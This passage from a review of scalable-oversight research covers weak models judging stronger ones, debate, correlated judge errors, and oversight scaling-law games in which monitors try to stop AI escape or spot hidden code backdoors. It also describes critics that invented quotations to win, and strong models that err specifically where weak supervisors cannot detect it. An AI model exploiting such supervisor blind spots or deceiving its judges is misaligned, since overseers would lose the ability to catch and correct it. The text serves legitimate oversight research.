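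The last column of the table gives the share of correct verdicts for which a review of the transcripts found that the judge had checked the solution for itself.

| Strong model and judge | Tasks each solves alone | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Judge checked, without and with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
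| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 73.7%, 65.2% | +7.3 or +14.0 points, depending on the prompt | 99%, 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B (code) | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B (code) | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67%, 53% |

In the three successful pairs, the critic classified solutions better than the judge did alone, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's claims as testimony rather than check them. The size of the capability gap doesn't explain the difference. The gap in solved tasks was almost the same for the larger Qwen pair and the gpt-oss pair, but only the Qwen judge benefited.

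Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong solutions. In the successful pairs, the critic lowered the judge's false positive rate by 7 to 10 points and left its rate of wrong rejections roughly unchanged. Debate theory predicts that a good opponent will have this effect, which is also the effect needed for training. A single critique produced nearly all of the effect, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

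The explanation is tentative because there were only five pairs, both conditions held or failed together in each, and the successful pairs were also the most capable. The judges that benefited ended up within 3 points of the critic's macro-F1, so adopting the critic's verdict would have worked about as well. A judge that checks the critic's claims is valuable mainly when the critic might mislead it, and these critics had not been trained to win. In the debate-training experiment with Gemini models, critics that were trained to win invented quotations.

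Cooperation may also be easier for a weak judge to follow than argument. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models resolve their disagreement step by step, and the judge checks the consensus. The weakest judge did 6.3% better on average with this method than with debate, but the two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. The method offers little protection against an error that both models make, because they have no disagreement to resolve.

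### People as judges

Most of these studies use weak models to stand in for people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested both people and weak models as judges. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. The researchers arranged for about half of the human judges to start with a false general belief about the topic.

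Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy changed it from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. The gain from debate is encouraging, but accuracy after reading one was still not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Combining the debate readers' votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%.

Models responded less consistently than people. Among models given no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall was not statistically significant, and Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Part of the contrast with people comes from differences in starting accuracy, since a judge that is already right 85% of the time has less room to improve than to get worse. Some models were also instructed to hold false beliefs, but a model that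 keeps such a belief after a debate may just be following instructions. Still, the results suggest that a protocol that works for one kind of judge may not work for another.

### Stronger models make less obvious mistakes

A judge's accuracy also depends on which model it is judging. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models judge one another's answers to problems in maths, general knowledge and reasoning. As the answering model got stronger, judges became slightly more likely to accept its right answers ($a$ in the selection formula) but much more likely to accept its wrong ones ($b$).

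Selection therefore helped weak models more. When GPT-4o filtered the answers of Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 2 27B, the gap between them shrank by 76%. The study also found that a judge's own ability to solve problems predicted its accuracy best on problems of medium difficulty. On very easy or very hard problems, a strong judge was often no more useful than a weak one.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) gives an extreme example from advanced mathematics. Claude Sonnet 4, a relatively weak judge for this material, marked nearly every solution step as correct, so it accepted almost all the correct steps but couldn't identify stronger models' errors.

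Giving the judge less to decide may help. *FormalJudge* (2026) has a language model extract simple facts from the record of an agent's actions, then uses a logic program to determine from those facts whether the agent deceived its user. Ordinary model judges became less accurate as the agents grew larger, and longer reasoning didn't reliably help. With the logic program, accuracy stayed above 90% for agents of every size, and a judge with 7 billion parameters did well at judging agents with 72 billion. The method requires a rule that someone can state formally, so it suits a question like "did the agent report a test it never ran?" better than "is this a good research plan?"

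### Judges that make the same mistakes

Two models can be equally accurate and still be more or less useful to each other, depending on whether they fail on the same questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this overlap as

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models agree and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would. On yes/no questions, for example, two independent models that are each right 80% of the time agree on 68% of questions. If they actually agree on 84%, $\kappa$ is 0.5. The full measure also takes account of the probabilities the models give to each answer.

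Judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them. Across nine judges, the correlation between marks and similarity averaged 0.84, and it remained between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the models being marked. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though Qwen2.5-7B scored lower on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41%, compared with 51% for Llama-3.1-70B).

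*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar overlap in errors across more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Both studies found that errors overlapped more among more accurate models, even those from different companies.

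This changes the arithmetic for a judge that works out its own answer and accepts whatever matches. Suppose it solves a share $j$ of problems, whether or not the agent has solved them, and repeats the agent's wrong answer in a share $m$ of the cases where both are wrong. It accepts right answers at rate $a = j$ and wrong ones at rate $b = (1-j)m$, so it improves the agent only if

$$j > \frac{m}{1+m}.$$

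The judge has to solve 5% of problems if $m$ is 5%, and 37.5% if $m$ is 60%. Shared errors therefore don't rule out a weak judge, but they greatly increase the percentage of problems it has to solve.

Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. If the judges' errors have an average correlation of $\phi$, a panel of $k$ judges is worth about

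$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\phi}$$

independent votes. With $\phi$ at 0.39, nine judges are worth 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges is worth more than 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Some of these errors may reflect real ambiguity, because the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that errors also overlapped between language models and a different kind of automated judge, and that moving to each vendor's more capable version didn't remove the overlap.

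Repeated checking has the same limit. If a judge has a 40% chance of missing a wrong answer on each independent check, about 6% of wrong answers pass three checks, but if it misses the same 40% every time, all 40% pass. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) therefore argues that researchers should test a judge on the agent's own errors, because a judge may catch random errors very well and still miss the ones that agent tends to make.

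Differences between models also help when a stronger model trains on a weaker one's labels. In 180 training runs by Goel and colleagues, the stronger student gained more on tasks where its errors overlapped less with the weaker supervisor's. They attribute part of the gain to knowledge the supervisor had and the student lacked. Their evidence comes from questions that the supervisor got right but a copy of the student trained on true labels got wrong. The student trained on the supervisor's labels answered 42% of these correctly.

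That evidence is weaker than it looks, because two runs of the same model differ by chance, and changing a wrong answer to a yes/no question always makes it right. The supervisors were also "weaker" only in the sense that they were smaller. After training on the task, they were 4.1 points more accurate than the students were before training.

### Oversight across a capability gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how quickly oversight fails as the gap between the models widens. They set models against each other in four games:

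- In Mafia, a group has to identify the one player who is secretly eliminating the others.
- In Debate, a judge has to pick the debater with the correct answer.
- In Backdoor Code, a reviewer has to spot a hidden flaw in a program.
- In Wargames, a monitor has to stop an AI from escaping a fictional company.

Each model received separate Elo ratings, as in chess, for playing the overseer and for playing its opponent. An overseer with rating $E_G$ beats an opponent with rating $E_H$ with probability

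$$P = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}.$$

The researchers then fitted lines relating these ratings to each model's general Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the attacker more than the reviewer, mainly because stronger attackers more often wrote a flaw that worked. In Debate, more capable judges did better, while the debaters' ratings hardly changed with general ability.

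They used the lines to calculate the chance of success if people trusted a weak model to oversee a slightly stronger one, then trusted that one to oversee the next, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose that an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an opponent of equal general ability, and that skill in both roles rises point for point with general ability. Against a system 400 points more capable, the overseer loses that advantage and wins 50% of the time. With one model in between, each step succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. With two in between, the overall figure falls to 56%, because the higher chance of success at each step doesn't make up for adding a third step.

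For a total gap of 400 points, which means that people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven, the calculated success rates with the best number of steps were low:

| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate's success rate is barely above the 50% that a judge would get by guessing. None of these numbers is a good forecast for real systems. Engels and colleagues never ran the chains, and they assumed that the steps were independent and that the fitted lines continued. The opponents were following instructions to deceive, and the overseers had no training for their role. The more durable finding is that the outcome depends heavily on whether added ability helps the overseer or its opponent more. Designers of an oversight method can measure this and try to change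 it.

### Whether each generation can judge the next

The hopeful case for weak supervision is a chain in which each generation of models judges only the next. No judge then has to oversee a vastly stronger system, and people need to check only the first generation directly. Some results support this. Claude Opus 4.5 became a much better judge of Opus 4.6 once it could read a critique, and passing labels through models of intermediate size helped in chess. Wang's comparison of judges also suggested that a judge's quality matters more than its advantage over the agent, so judges that improve with each generation might remain useful.

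Developers already train on models' ratings to some extent. Elasky and colleagues, citing the 2025 technical reports on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3, write that training on tasks without checkable answers relies heavily on expert labels, model ratings or both. That doesn't establish whether the graders were weaker than the models they trained. Knowing a grader's name and size would help little, but its error rates on the trained model's own answers, at the start and end of training, would be informative.

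Shared training data is one reason to expect the chain to fail. If successive generations learn from much the same text, and partly from each other's outputs, each judge may miss the errors its successor makes. Taking the judge from another developer probably helps only a little. In their largest comparison, Kim and colleagues tested 349 models on the same question set. When two models from different companies and with different architectures were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 40% of the time. Sharing a company added about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture added about 8. The chain can also include programs, experiments and human experts, which can check some of the work and whose errors are likely to differ more from the agent's.

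The choice of tasks may also make weak judges look better than they are. Researchers need true answers to measure a judge, so they choose maths, code and puzzles, where checking is often easier than solving. Nobody knows whether the same judges would do as well on a research proposal whose flaw will take years to appear. Defenders can fairly reply that the judges never saw the true answers, and that researchers have to calibrate a method on something. Kenton and colleagues (2024) describe a test closer to the real problem, called *sandwiching*, in which non-experts supervise a model on a task they can't do themselves, and experts who can do it check the result afterwards. This extends the evidence to harder judgements, but only to those the experts can check.

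Many of the best training results also depend on stopping points chosen with true labels. A developer without such labels could pay experts to provide some at intervals. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) analyses a related trade-off between a cheap, unreliable check and an expensive, reliable one, and notes that keeping both kinds of error low may require using the expensive check more often. The cost is therefore likely to rise as the judge falls further behind the agent. Another option is to make the stopping point matter less, as the critic in the Gemini experiment did by keeping accuracy near its peak. A developer could also choose the stopping point on tasks with known answers and apply it to the rest, but this works only if the agent learns to exploit the judge at the same rate on both sets of tasks.

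Evidence from production training is still thin, and the one production test of a weak-to-strong method described earlier found no clear gain.

### Good behaviour only where the supervisor can see

A more troubling possibility is that the agent improves on everything the supervisor understands but gets worse on the rest, so the supervisor's own measurements look good throughout. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Super(ficial)-alignment* by training models of different sizes to recognise the less harmful of two responses.

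A weak model supplied the labels. One copy of the strong model trained on these labels alone. Another copy also had a conflicting goal, either a direct reward for choosing the harmful response or extra training on examples of helpfulness. The researchers then looked at the cases that the first copy got right and the second got wrong. They counted a model as knowing a case if, after training on true labels, it gave the correct answer a probability of at least 75%. Their *deception score* is

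$$\frac{\text{new errors on cases that the strong model knows and the weak model does not}}{\text{all new errors}}.$$

If the conflicting goal causes 100 new errors, and 40 of them are on cases that only the strong model knows, the score is 0.4. In the reward-modelling experiments, scores were mostly between 0.2 and a little over 0.5, and they rose as the gap between the two models widened. Part of the rise is automatic, because a stronger model knows more cases that the weak one doesn't. But in the plotted comparison, the score rose faster than the share of such cases.

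Yang and colleagues take this to mean that stronger models are more prone to deceive. A simpler explanation is that the weak model's labels are more often uncertain or wrong on cases outside its knowledge, so they do less to counteract the conflicting goal there. The strong model would then make most of its new errors on those cases, even if it couldn't identify them. This would also explain why training only on the weak model's correct, confident labels didn't help, since those labels provide no direct supervision on those cases. Most of the models tested were also small and old, from GPT-2 to Mistral 7B, though further tests with Llama 3 models of up to 70 billion parameters gave similar results.

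The practical danger is the same whether or not the stronger model misleads the supervisor intentionally, because the supervisor can't detect the damage either way. Placing a model of intermediate strength between them lowered the deception score, but much of the problem remained. Expert checks could help more if developers focused them on cases where the supervisor's confidence is lowest instead of sampling evenly. This would catch errors in those cases, but not errors the supervisor makes with high confidence.
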